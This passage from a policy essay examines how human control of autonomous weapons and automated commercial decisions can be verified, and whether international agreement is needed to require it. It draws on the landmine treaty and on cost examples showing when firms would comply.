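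Human control of weapons is much harder to check. Inspectors can count missiles and launchers, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's decision. An army could change the software within hours of passing an inspection. Governments also keep such software secret because an enemy could use it to defeat the weapon.

The new description of autonomous weapons may make this worse. An earlier draft from the expert group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described them as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology, while the final version only requires the parts to operate together. As EJIL: Talk! points out, a military network may take data from one sensor in the morning and another later, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon.

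In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check, after an attack, whether a human had decided on it. Each weapon would record what the operator saw and did. The army would keep the record secret but lodge a short code calculated from it, which would no longer match if anyone changed the record. If other countries questioned an attack, the army could release the record for them to check against the code. This would make it harder to invent a human decision after the event, but it wouldn't stop an army from recording a false one at the time, or show that the operator had understood the situation.

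People's authority to stop a system is easier to demonstrate, because inspectors can order a ship's remote captain or a bank's staff to halt it and time how long that takes. This shows whether people can stop the system, but not whether they would notice when they should.

### Whether everyone has to agree

Wide agreement is most needed where a country cannot enforce a rule by denying access to its market. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down human authority, and their argument is most convincing in these cases, which include weapons and the use of AI to develop better AI. A company developing AI this way may sell nothing while it does so, which makes it hard for a foreign government to insist that humans approve the work. That government could refuse to admit the finished product, but by then the company would already have the stronger system.

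The treaty against landmines shows what can happen to an agreement without the main military powers. Canada and other willing governments negotiated it in 1997 outside the consensus talks in Geneva. It did a lot of good for a quarter of a century. More than 160 countries joined, and legal trade in the mines almost stopped. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which the treaty did not bind.

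Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a duty to act whatever their rivals do. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. They are concerned with human extinction, so the argument would cover control of very powerful AI but hardly decisions about loans or truckloads. Even for very powerful AI, it is unclear who would make a large country comply.

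A country does not need a worldwide agreement to regulate most commercial decisions. It can set conditions for anyone who serves its customers, and if its market is large, some firms may follow its rules elsewhere too, as Bradford's theory predicts. The minimum tax shows that a group of large economies can change the behaviour of small ones that would rather not cooperate.

Market size matters less to whether a firm stays when the firm pays for review on each decision. The dispatch firm earned about $2.47 per decision in the territory that required sign-off, and human review cost it $1.10 per decision after subtracting what it saved by catching mistakes. It would do better to stay whether the territory had five million people or 500 million, as long as profits and reviews shrank together. A small country can therefore require sign-off without giving firms a reason to leave if they earn more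 on each decision there than the review costs.

The number of countries in an agreement matters more when a rule imposes a fixed cost, such as redesigning a system so that people can understand and stop it. Suppose the redesign costs a firm $3 million a year, and the firm makes a profit of $1.5 million a year in each of three small countries. If only one of them requires the redesign, the firm will leave that country. If all three require it and accept the same design, the firm will stay whatever other countries do, because leaving all three would lose it $4.5 million a year.

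Lancieri expects governments to try forming clubs of like-minded countries, but even there each member may want the others to adopt its own design. If three members end up with different designs, the firm would have to pay $3 million for each, in markets worth $1.5 million each, and would leave all three.
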